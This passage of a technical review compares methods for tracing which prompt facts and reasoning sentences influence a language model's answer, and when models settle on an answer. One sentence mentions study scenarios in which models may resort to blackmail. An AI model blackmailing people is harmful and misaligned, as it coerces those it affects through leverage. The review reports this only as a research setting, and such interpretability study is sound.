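Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with five other methods on prompts of 1,024 tokens, using only questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly. Besides the variable-tracking puzzle, they used retrieval tasks, in which the model has to find sentences such as "The special magic number for X is Y" in a pile of essays, and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one paragraph. The recovery rates for some of these tasks were:

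| Task | FlashTrace | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Variable tracking, 4 links | 75.5% | 25.3% |
| Variable tracking, 10 links | 51.4% | 17.3% |
| HotpotQA | 38.4% | 33.5% |
| Retrieval, 2 questions at once | 48.3% | 47.1% |
| Retrieval, 8 questions at once | 7.5% | 7.6% |

FlashTrace does much better than the other methods on variable tracking, where the model must work through the later lines of the chain to reach the early ones, or the reverse. It adds little on simple retrieval, because the model copies the answer almost directly from the prompt. With eight questions at once, it does slightly worse than AttnLRP, and all six methods do worse than picking tokens at random.

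The metric may partly explain that last result. It counts only the planted sentences as relevant, so a method is marked down for giving high scores to the question, even though the question certainly affects the answer. Eight questions take up more of the prompt than two, and may push the planted sentences out of the top tenth. Even a perfect ranking also cannot reach 100% when the relevant tokens make up more than a tenth of the prompt, as they probably do in HotpotQA, where whole paragraphs count as relevant.

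For ordinary questions nobody has a list of the relevant tokens, so researchers delete text instead. They remove the highest-scoring part of the prompt, then the next, and so on, and after each step they measure how likely the model still is to write the original text. The RISE score is the average of these probabilities:

$$\text{RISE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k$$

A lower RISE score is better, because removing the most important parts first should make the answer's probability fall early. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 1 and the prompt contains four facts. If deleting the facts one at a time in the order a method recommends lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, that method's RISE score is the average, 0.175. If another method's order lowers it to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, its score is 0.575.

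RISE depends only on the order of the scores. The MAS score adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the sizes of the effects. In the example, deleting the first fact removed 60% of the probability, so a method that gave that fact 60% of the total score would get no penalty at that step, and a method that gave it 95% would get a penalty of 0.35. MAS averages these penalties over all the steps and adds the average to RISE, so again lower is better. Pan and colleagues delete 5% of the prompt at a time, so the test takes 20 runs per answer. Both scores share the weaknesses of deletion, including that a prompt with parts missing is unlike anything the model normally reads.

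By these measures FlashTrace has a smaller lead. The closest competitor is usually Information Flow Routes (IFR), an earlier method that uses the same proximity measure one token at a time. On MorehopQA, a set of questions that need three or more steps, FlashTrace has a RISE score of 0.128 against IFR's 0.146, and on competition mathematics 0.348 against 0.354. On the retrieval, variable-tracking and HotpotQA tasks, IFR has the better MAS score in six of eleven cases, including the four-link puzzle where FlashTrace recovered three times as many of the relevant tokens. A method can do well on one test and not the other, and it's not obvious which should count for more. The deletion scores measure the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, and the reasoning is usually much longer. A prompt token can therefore score highly because it supports a passage of reasoning that had little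 to do with the answer.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the second pass. In Pan and colleagues' own MorehopQA results, adding it changes RISE only from 0.127 to 0.128 and MAS from 0.209 to 0.205, which doesn't support their claim that its effect is significant. FlashTrace's lead over IFR on these questions must come almost entirely from treating the answer as one span. The second pass does move score from the reasoning to the prompt, as intended, but this barely changes the deletion test results.

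FlashTrace is much faster than IFR. With a 100-token prompt and 5,000 tokens of generated text to explain, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds and IFR took more than 38 minutes on the same five data-centre GPUs. Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with an exhaustive version that traces every reasoning token separately. On MorehopQA, the exhaustive version took 11.2 seconds per answer and FlashTrace took 0.72, but FlashTrace's RISE score was 10% worse and its MAS score 6% worse. For most purposes, the extra speed seems worth the somewhat worse scores.

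But the accuracy tests don't go nearly as far as the speed tests. When Pan and colleagues grouped answers by the length of the reasoning, the MAS score stayed stable, but the groups ranged only from about 46 tokens to somewhat over 399. The responses that Bogdan and colleagues studied in *Thought Anchors* averaged more than 4,000. Pan and colleagues did test prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, and FlashTrace kept its lead in RISE, but influence may pass through many more steps in long reasoning than in a long prompt before it reaches the answer. Both models they tested have only 8 billion parameters. Whether two passes are enough for a 10,000-token chain of thought from a much larger model is an open question.

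### Tracing through a graph of sentences

A slightly earlier method tackles the same problem by working with sentences, which are fewer than tokens. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) observe that most methods for explaining a long answer score the prompt's influence on each part of the answer and add up the results, but ignore how one generated sentence influences the next.

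Their own method, CAGE, keeps those links. It scores every sentence for its influence on every later one, using whatever attribution method the analyst prefers. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. These scores form a graph whose arrows run from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. To find out how much a fact in the prompt influenced the answer, CAGE multiplies the scores along each path from the fact to the answer and adds the products.

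Suppose 0.1 of the influence on the loan decision comes from the missed payments in the prompt and 0.9 from the sentence about the thin margin. The influence on that sentence comes 0.5 from the income and 0.5 from the sentence about signs of strain, which depends entirely on the missed payments. The missed payments then score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 and the income scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A method that looked only at direct links to the decision would give all the prompt's credit to the missed payments and none to the income.

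If the matrix $A$ holds the direct influences, $A^2$ holds the influences over two steps, $A^3$ those over three, and so on, and the sum over all paths is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The series ends because no arrow points backwards. FlashTrace's formula for combining passes uses the same idea, but it stops after two steps and treats all the reasoning as a single block. CAGE leaves none of the score on the reasoning, and the scores on the prompt always add up to 1.

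Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets. It improved RISE and MAS scores in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% to 16% depending on the dataset. Some of the improvements are tiny, such as from 0.185 to 0.184, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to luck.

They also inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences of arithmetic word problems, then counted how many real sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score. CAGE raised that proportion by 40% on average, and in one case more than doubled it, from 20% to 46%. But in 16 of 20 settings, more than half of the real sentences still fell outside that range. The measure is also debatable because it assumes that every real sentence matters about equally, and a sentence that introduces a character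 may matter less than one that contains a number.

One example in the paper shows how easy it is to read more into a graph than it shows. A model had to copy three facts from a list and chose numbers 2, 3 and 5. When Walker and Ewetz used CAGE to explain the last two, it assigned some of the credit to number 2. They interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already used to avoid repeating itself. That may be right, but number 2 would also get some credit if the later sentences drew on the first copied sentence for any other reason, such as its format.

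In practice, setting negative scores to zero also hides whatever made an answer less likely. If a good income made a refusal less likely, its score for "Decline" would be negative and CAGE would set it to zero, although the applicant might want to know that it had counted in their favour. Walker and Ewetz accept this loss because, with negative scores, signs flip from one step to the next and real influences cancel out. Without the scaling, some scores also grow uncontrollably. When they allowed negative scores and removed the scaling for a deletion-based method on Qwen3-8B, its RISE score worsened from 0.186 to 0.214, though that was still better than the 0.246 it scored without a graph.

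The bigger obstacle for long chains of thought is the amount of computation CAGE needs. Pan and colleagues point out that this limits its use on long texts. To build a graph, CAGE needs a separate explanation for every generated sentence, and with the slower attribution methods each explanation takes many runs.

### Leaving out one unit at a time

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, June 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method from IBM Research that scores every pair with less computation. It divides the prompt into sentences or lines, and the reasoning and answer into paragraphs. It then removes one of these units, feeds the remaining text to the model and measures the probability the model assigns to each later unit of the original text. Because the model doesn't generate new text, a single run shows how removing that unit affects everything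 after it. A text with 10 units in the prompt and 90 in the response needs about 100 runs to score all of its pairs.

AttriCoT describes each unit of the response with a linear equation. If $L_t$ is the average log probability of the tokens in unit $t$, then

$$L_t = \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, [x_s \text{ present}] + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, [y_\tau \text{ present}] + \gamma_t + \text{error}$$

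Each bracket is 1 if the unit is in the text and 0 if it is missing. The $\alpha$s are the scores of the units in the prompt, the $\beta$s are those of the earlier units in the response, and AttriCoT chooses them to fit the measurements as closely as possible. When it removes only one unit at a time, the fit is exact and each score is the drop in log probability that the removal caused. For example, if the average log probability of the sentence about the thin margin falls from −0.2 to −1.0 when AttriCoT removes the income from the prompt, the income scores 0.8. The equations are needed only when AttriCoT also removes units in pairs. Wei and colleagues tried this with twice as many runs, and it usually improved the results slightly, often by less than 1%.

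The scores can be negative, so a fact that made the refusal less likely would still be visible. But AttriCoT doesn't trace influence back through the chain. When it removes the missed payments from the prompt, the sentences about them stay in the reasoning, so the score for the answer measures only a direct effect and will usually be small. To trace the answer back to the prompt, a reader still has to follow the direct links that the method identifies.

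A linear equation also works only if effects add up, and they don't when the same point appears twice in the text. Removing either mention may have almost no effect, even though removing both has a large one. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations and single removals limit their method.

The researchers tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters and five sets of questions, from school mathematics to logic puzzles. For each unit, they removed the earlier units with the highest scores, up to a fifth of the total, and measured how far the unit's log probability fell. The closest competitor was the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors*, which also removes one piece at a time but measures how the model's predictions change for all possible tokens, rather than only for the tokens it wrote. AttriCoT did better in 19 of 20 comparisons, and its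 lead on school mathematics ranged from 3% to 19%. However, the test slightly favors AttriCoT because it measures the log probability of the original text, which AttriCoT also uses to rank units.

Wei and colleagues asked reasoning models which earlier units in their own text mattered most for a given unit, and put the same question to the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. On school mathematics, even the best of the resulting rankings achieved only 43% to 71% of AttriCoT's score. Even for a capable model, reading a chain of thought is a poor way to work out which parts of it depend on which.

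Wei and colleagues also used the scores for every pair of units to measure how the models' reliance on the prompt changes over a response. At each point, they divided the average score of the units in the prompt by the average score of all earlier units. A ratio above 1 means a typical unit of the prompt matters more than a typical earlier unit.

The ratio starts high, when the model is restating the problem, and falls as the model builds on its own work. It begins to rise again between 20% and 40% of the way through and peaks between 50% and 80%, with the peak coming later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model has found an answer by then and is checking it against the question, though they have not yet tested this. If they are right, the prompt still directly influences the reasoning long after the first few paragraphs, and a trace would miss some of that influence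 if it were based on the assumption that the model reads the question once and then relies only on its earlier reasoning.

Part of the rise may come from how the ratio is calculated, though. In the same data, a paragraph's influence on later ones drops steeply within a few steps and then stays low. As the response grows, more of the earlier paragraphs are too far back to have much influence, which lowers the average that the ratio divides by. The ratio would then rise even if the model relied on the prompt no more than before. Wei and colleagues corrected a similar distortion in another of their measures, and the same pattern was less clear when they used the prompt's share of the total score instead of a ratio of averages. The calculation cannot explain why the ratio falls after its peak, so the model probably does return to the question, but less than the curves suggest.

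## Which reasoning steps change the answer?

Testing whether a different step would have changed the answer requires resampling, because methods that trace an answer back to the prompt can't show this. Bogdan and colleagues reran the model from each sentence of their 20 mathematics responses and compared the answers. They also tried two methods that examine the model's internals and need less compute.

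One of the 20 responses answers the question of how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in binary. The correct answer is 19, because each of the five digits corresponds to four bits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model soon reached 20. In sentence 12 it raised the possibility that a leading zero might affect the count, but in sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430, worked out that this lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ and so takes 19 bits, noted the conflict with its earlier 20, and rechecked its arithmetic. It suggested the leading zero as the reason for the difference only after these steps.

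Sentence 13 was the most important according to the resampling results, though a reader might instead credit sentence 12, which names the source of the error, or the line where 19 first appears.

### What forced answers miss

A simpler way to look for the decisive step is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times per sentence, adding words such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and comparing the answers from just before and just after the sentence. By this measure, calculations were the most important type of sentence.

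The interruption itself partly produces that result. A model that has to answer right after sentence 13 has decided to convert the number but hasn't done so yet, so the decision can't improve its answer. The answers improve only once the calculation is in the text, so the improvement is attributed to the calculation, even though the model may have been almost certain to do it after choosing that approach. Forced answers measure a sentence's direct effect on an immediate answer, but not its effect through what the model would have written next. In the 66666 example, they therefore don't detect the importance of the change of approach at sentence 13.

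### Counterfactual importance

Counterfactual importance is how much the distribution of answers changes when a sentence with a different meaning replaces the original one. To measure it for a sentence $S$, Bogdan and colleagues take four steps:

1. They keep the reasoning up to and including $S$ and let the model continue to an answer 100 times.
2. They cut the reasoning off just before $S$ and let the model continue 100 times. Each of these runs begins with a replacement sentence, $T$.
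3. They discard the runs in which $T$ means much the same as $S$.
4. They compare the answers from the first step with those from the runs that are left.

For the third step, a small language model turns the original sentence and its replacement into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, and the researchers calculate how similar the two lists are. They discard replacements with a similarity above the median of 0.8, which removes about half of all replacements.

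The comparison in the fourth step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $P(a)$ is the share of runs that end in answer $a$ without the sentence, and $Q(a)$ is the share with it, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

When the shares are the same, every logarithm is zero and so is the total. Suppose the bank's model declines the loan in 90% of runs that include the sentence about the thin margin, and in 60% of runs where a different sentence replaces it. With only two possible answers, the sentence scores

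$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.243 + 0.555 \approx 0.31$$

The filter can change this score a lot. Suppose 70 of the 100 replacements restate the point about the margin and still lead to a refusal 90% of the time, and only the other 30 lead to the 60% rate. Without the filter, the refusal rate would be 81% and the score would drop to about 0.04, even though the point matters just as much.

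Because the model rewrites everything after the sentence, the score measures the sentence's total effect on the answer. In the 66666 response, the share of runs that ended in the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in other runs instead of sentence 13. The two that led to the right answer proposed converting the entire number. Another stated the fact the model needed, that the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, but that run ended in a wrong answer.

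A KL score has no sign. A sentence that raises refusals from 60% to 90% scores the same as one that raises approvals from 60% to 90%. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object to this, and also point out that shifts among irrelevant wrong answers can inflate the score. They prefer a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = P(\text{original answer after the step}) - P(\text{original answer before the step})$$

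The advantage shows whether a step moved the model towards its eventual answer or away from it. But it uses no filter, so in the loan example it would compare 90% with 81% and give the sentence about the margin only 0.09. It measures how much the chance of reaching the eventual answer changed when the model wrote this sentence rather than whatever it would typically write there, whereas counterfactual importance estimates what would happen if the model made a different point.

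Du and colleagues also criticise the filter because it leaves few runs when the model is nearly certain what to write next. Bogdan and colleagues accept that their scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten runs. Calculations are among the sentences with the fewest different replacements, so their scores are probably among the noisiest. But the scores are KL divergences, which can't be negative, so noise tends to push low scores up and is more likely to exaggerate the importance of calculations than to hide it.

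### Plans and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They picked ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because no single step could make much difference on a problem it always gets right. They took one correct and one incorrect response to each, and left out everything after the point where more than 98% of runs gave the same answer.

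GPT-4o then sorted the sentences by function. Calculations made up 33% of them, recalled facts 20%, plans 16%, and expressions of uncertainty 14%. The last group includes backtracking sentences that begin with "Wait". On average, plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. The same pattern appeared in R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten questions. Ten questions and two models are fairly limited evidence for a general claim, particularly as both models learned to reason from the same larger model, DeepSeek R1.

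The model may still need its calculations despite this finding. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression piece by piece. Each piece may be necessary, but if the model would reach the right answer from any point in the reasoning, writing the next piece doesn't change its chance of success. Plans score highly because the model could easily have done something else at those points.

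Plans appear less important in later results. Du and colleagues ran a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, 50 times from each step, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. When the model used long reasoning and answered correctly, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were most often consequential. When it answered incorrectly, statements of the final answer were. A model this small probably makes more arithmetic errors, so its answer depends more on each calculation. The missing filter and the different way of dividing the text may also contribute to the difference from earlier results.

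Only about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential when it answered without long reasoning, and even fewer were with long reasoning. A step's type is a poor guide to its importance. In one geometry problem, the model produced two self-checks with nearly the same wording. The first, about a possible error in the problem setup, did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. A later one, about a possible error in the coordinates of point A, led to a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

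Other language models are poor at identifying such steps from the text. Among the models that Du and colleagues tried without special training, the best scored one ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort steps into important and removable ones. It was right at most 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A small classifier that used the reasoning model's internal values instead of its text was right at least 80% of the time.

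Nikankin and colleagues instead count a step as important if deleting it stops the model from reaching the correct answer. They cut off the reasoning once the model had enough to answer correctly, then deleted steps for as long as it still could. In five models, including the one from *Thought Anchors*, 18% to 31% of the steps remained on average. Attempts to sort these remaining steps by function were inconclusive, so they do not confirm that plans matter most. But the test forces an answer after each deletion, so it has the same bias against plans as the forced answers above. Deleting steps in random order worked almost as well, leaving 22% to 33%. Many different sets of steps are probably enough to reach the answer. If so, a step's importance depends partly on which others remain.

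Models also write many plans and checks that they don't need. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) studied models whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. The researchers changed how much four such models used the experts associated with planning, reflection or restatement. The models then wrote a median of 30% less, and their accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Most of the reduction was in text that models write after solving the problem, which Bogdan and colleagues had excluded. Plans may therefore matter a great deal before the model has settled on an answer, even if a plan picked at random from a full response may change nothing.

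### Two methods that look inside the model

Resampling is slow because a response of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations, even though the runs that start after one sentence also serve as the runs that start before the next. Bogdan and colleagues therefore tried two methods that use the model's attention.

One method is to look for attention heads that focus on a handful of sentences. Most heads spread their attention fairly evenly. For each head, the researchers average the attention weights between the tokens of every pair of sentences, then calculate how much attention each sentence receives from those at least four sentences later. They identify the focused heads using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the others, and call them receiver heads. A sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets from these heads.

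Receiver heads attend most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and very little to calculations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the same method to a related 7-billion-parameter model and also found that many of the high-scoring sentences were plans or reflections. In the 66666 response, the high-scoring sentences divide the text into stages: setting up the decimal conversion, carrying it out, finding the number of bits, noticing the conflict with 20 and checking the arithmetic.

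Receiver heads seem to be a real feature of these models, though not a sharply defined one. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis tend to attend to the same sentences, with a correlation of 0.60, but the correlation is 0.45 even for randomly chosen heads. Bogdan and colleagues also tested how switching heads off affects accuracy. The unmodified model solved 64% of a set of problems. Switching off 512 of its 1,920 heads lowered this to 28% for receiver heads and 37% for other heads from the same layers. With 128 heads switched off, accuracy hardly changed in either case.

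A high attention score doesn't prove that a sentence influenced anything. The score also depends on the sentence's position, because sentences late in a response compete with more earlier sentences for attention. Attention can still help identify useful places in a text. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* describes "anchor" tokens, which models repeatedly attend to, and "planner" tokens, where models attend to earlier text to set up a new step. Giving both kinds more weight in training made models more accurate on hard mathematics.

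The other method, attention suppression, does test for influence. The researchers keep the whole text unchanged but prevent all later tokens from attending to one sentence. They then measure how much the model's probabilities for each later token change, again as a KL divergence, and average the results within each later sentence. The paper takes the logarithm of each change before averaging, but the published code does not. Wei and colleagues found that the code's version gave better results with all four models they tested on school mathematics.

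In the 66666 response, attention suppression shows which sentences depend on earlier ones. Sentence 12, which begins a check of the initial answer of 20, strongly affects sentence 43, which restates the new result of 19, and sentence 66, which suggests that leading zeros don't count. Sentence 32, which gives the decimal value, affects the decision to check that value and the confirmation that it was correct. Bogdan and colleagues interpret these links as a pattern of self-correction, in which conflicting conclusions lead the model to look for an explanation. That is plausible, but they selected the strongest links themselves from a single response, and a careful reader could have reached much the same interpretation from the text alone.

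The methods differ in what they hold fixed and so in the kind of effect they capture:

| Method | What the researchers do | What the score captures |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Stop the reasoning and demand an answer | Direct effect on an answer given at once |
| Counterfactual importance | Replace the sentence and let the model continue | Total effect on the final answer |
| Receiver heads | Observe attention without changing anything | How much later text attends to the sentence, which may or may not reflect influence |
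| Attention suppression | Hide the sentence but keep the later text | Direct effect on each later sentence |

The effect in the last row is direct in the sense that no later words change. Hiding a sentence still changes the model's internal values at every later token, so part of the effect can be indirect, through the sentences in between. Like deleting a sentence, hiding one also puts the model in a situation that never occurs in normal use.

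### How far the methods agree

To compare the methods, Bogdan and colleagues also used resampling to measure how one sentence affects another. They took the share of runs in which a particular later sentence, or a very similar one, appears when the earlier sentence is present, and subtracted the share when a different sentence replaces the earlier one. One question in their set is how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number a book's pages. Remarking that the difference seemed large made the model 32 percentage points more likely to say it would go through each step again.

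They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two methods put everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The averages over the 20 responses were:

| Methods compared | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Attention suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
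| Receiver heads and attention suppression | 0.19 |

These correlations are weak. For two items picked at random, a correlation of 0.20 means the two methods would agree on which mattered more roughly 57% of the time, and 0.34 means about 62%, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement is consistent, though. Attention suppression and resampling were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 responses, and receiver heads and resampling in 18.

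Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. A plan can have a small direct effect on a sentence 50 lines later but a large total effect, so even perfect methods would disagree. The correlation is higher for nearby sentences, which fits this explanation. Noise also lowers agreement, because the difference between two shares from 100 runs each can easily be off by 7 percentage points, which is likely more than the effect of many sentences. When Du and colleagues used half of their runs to predict which steps counted as consequential in the other half, the score was only about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 is perfect.

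Even with these explanations, the weak correlation isn't evidence that the methods identify the same sentences. Some of the agreement could come from distance alone, because neighbouring sentences tend to affect each other strongly by any measure. The methods also differ on self-checks as a category, which get a lot of attention from receiver heads but have fairly low counterfactual importance. The methods mainly agree on the broad pattern that plans and expressions of uncertainty rank above calculations.

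An auditor who wants to know which sentence in a single response tipped the loan decision needs to measure each sentence's total effect, which requires resampling. Receiver-head scores take almost no extra computation once the model has processed the text, and could help the auditor decide where to resample first, but they would miss many of the sentences that matter. Attention suppression is better for finding out which earlier statements a particular sentence relied on.

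### Steps that come back

Even with the filter, counterfactual importance can understate how much a sentence matters, because the filter checks only the sentence that directly replaces the original. If the model makes the same point a few lines later, the run still counts as one without the original sentence.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by removing the idea each time it returns. They resample from the original sentence and search the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the similarity is above a threshold, they cut the text at that point and resample from there. They repeat this until the idea no longer appears or they reach a set limit. The number of times the idea comes back is the sentence's resilience. A resilience of 0 means the idea disappeared at the first attempt, and a high score means something in the prompt or the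 earlier reasoning keeps leading the model back to it.

They then measure importance using only runs in which nothing similar to the removed sentence appears after the cut. Suppose that, after the sentence about the margin is removed, the idea returns in 80 of 100 runs, and 90% of those runs end in refusal. In the other 20, the idea doesn't return, and 50% end in refusal. With the original sentence in place, the refusal rate is 90%. Using all 100 runs, the rate without the sentence is 82% and the importance is about 0.03. Using only the 20 runs without the idea, the importance is 0.51. The margin does affect the answer, but its importance looks small across all 100 runs because the model is very likely to think of it again.

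The choice of importance measure can change a study's conclusions. In scenarios where models may resort to blackmail, all types of sentences had about the same importance under the original measure, but plans had the most under the stricter one.

The stricter measure can be biased because it selects runs by what happens after the cut. A model heading towards approval for another reason, such as a more generous reading of the income, is less likely to mention a thin margin. Keeping only the runs that never mention it therefore favours approvals, even if the sentence has no effect. The bias is probably worst for plans, since a model seldom does something in a run that never contains a plan to do it. The original measure probably underestimates the effect of ideas that tend to return, while the stricter one may overestimate it.

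Both measures also depend on judging similarity one sentence at a time. For example, "So that settles it" can mean opposite things in two runs and still be treated as the same sentence. Nikankin and colleagues found that their classifier was 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate when given a step without the preceding reasoning, and they warn that methods that represent steps in isolation may miss what makes them important.

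Resampling already takes a lot of compute, and removing an idea repeatedly takes even more. Macar and colleagues call this the main limitation of resampling, and think the method is better suited to studying a response afterwards than to monitoring a model while it works. They suggest choosing more carefully which sentences to resample most. That would help most in long responses, where the answer may be fixed well before the end.

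## How much of the reasoning is written after the answer is settled?

An answer can settle long before the model stops writing. To find out when, researchers force the model to answer after each sentence and record the probability of each possible answer. Suppose the bank's model has a 30% chance of declining the loan if it must answer before reasoning, and a 20%, 45%, 92% and 98% chance after its first, second, third and fourth sentences. The third sentence, about the thin margin, is then the commitment point, after which the model's answer no longer changes.

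The test can't fully establish the last part of that definition, because it covers only the text the model wrote. Showing that other continuations would lead to the same answer requires resampling. Bogdan and colleagues used resampling, but most studies rely on the test, which needs less compute.

### Early answering before reasoning models

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried two forms of the test on a 175-billion-parameter assistant prompted to think step by step. Its reasoning averaged only four sentences. In the first form, early answering, they cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did after the full reasoning. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than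 60% of the time.

In the second form, the researchers inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. When they changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, and since 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%. If its answer had not depended on the written reasoning, it would still have chosen 7.2%. The two forms ranked the eight tasks in almost the same order.

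Models did not always rely more on their reasoning when it improved their accuracy more. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet AQuA was the only task where the answers depended more on the written reasoning.

How often reasoning changed the answer also depended on model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, reasoning changed the answer less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model that can already answer confidently needs its reasoning less.

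### A sudden move to the final answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied early answering to three open-weight reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B. The questions came from two sets of competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, and GPQA Diamond. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence $i$, they place the commitment point at the sentence with the largest rise:

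$$i^* = \arg\max_i\, (p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Confidence usually rises abruptly. In 3,119 mathematics responses from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, and confidence stayed high afterwards. The rise came after only 13% to 23% of Gemma's reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and after 43% to 68% of gpt-oss-20b's. Before the rise, the models often favoured a different answer for a while and then dropped it.

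Scalena and colleagues also tested whether the text after the commitment point still mattered, by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to 5. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before that point and made the model answer there, it kept its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. The two tests are not quite equivalent, because in the second the model could still read the intact earlier text, while in the first it had no later text that might correct the errors. Changing half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text still had some effect. The model may partly copy its answer from the last place where it appears.

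They then trained a small classifier to recognise from the model's internal values when the model had settled on an answer, and used it to stop the reasoning early. They report cutting the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss, but the 55% comes from tests of how well the classifier located the commitment point in Gemma and Qwen. Their accuracy results for gpt-oss-20b are more modest. On MATH-500, stopping at the classifier's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

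### How the definition moves the commitment point

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treated the answer as settled at its last change rather than at the largest rise in confidence. Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries, and in those cases it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Using a classifier to stop early could save 500 tokens per query, with a 2% drop in accuracy.

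The paper's title describes some tasks better than others. Not counting changes that lasted only a few sentences, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 1.2% of tasks that asked it to choose a software tool, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 76.5% of mathematics questions. Many of the unchanged answers are probably to questions the model could answer without reasoning. Scalena and colleagues dropped every such question that the model got right.

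Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort. Scalena and colleagues found that the model wrote 32% to 57% of its reasoning after its largest rise in confidence, which they count as the point where it settles on an answer. Datta and colleagues found that only 25% of its reasoning in mathematics came after its last change of answer. The different definitions probably account for some of this gap, since the answer can still change after the largest rise in confidence.

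*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) uses an even stricter rule, counting a run as settled only once the answer is correct at that point and at every later one. It tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 on adding four- and six-digit numbers. Across all conditions, at most 18.8% of runs had settled halfway through the reasoning, and at most 44.4% had settled after 80% of it. The model could often give the right sum before it began to reason, but did much worse when interrupted in the middle and recovered towards the end. Dalton attributes the drop to the column-by-column method, because an interruption partway through tends to draw out a partial result. Under this rule, one stray wrong answer postpones the commitment point, and a run that settles on a wrong sum never reaches it.

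Models sometimes settle early on wrong answers, so settling early doesn't show that a model has solved the problem. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about pictures, on multiple-choice questions. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option was already ahead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead. Datta and colleagues used harder tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, where accuracy was 5.2%, they found that half of the reasoning came after the last change of answer, compared with 16% on AIME 2026, where accuracy was 72.7%.

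### What makes an answer settle early

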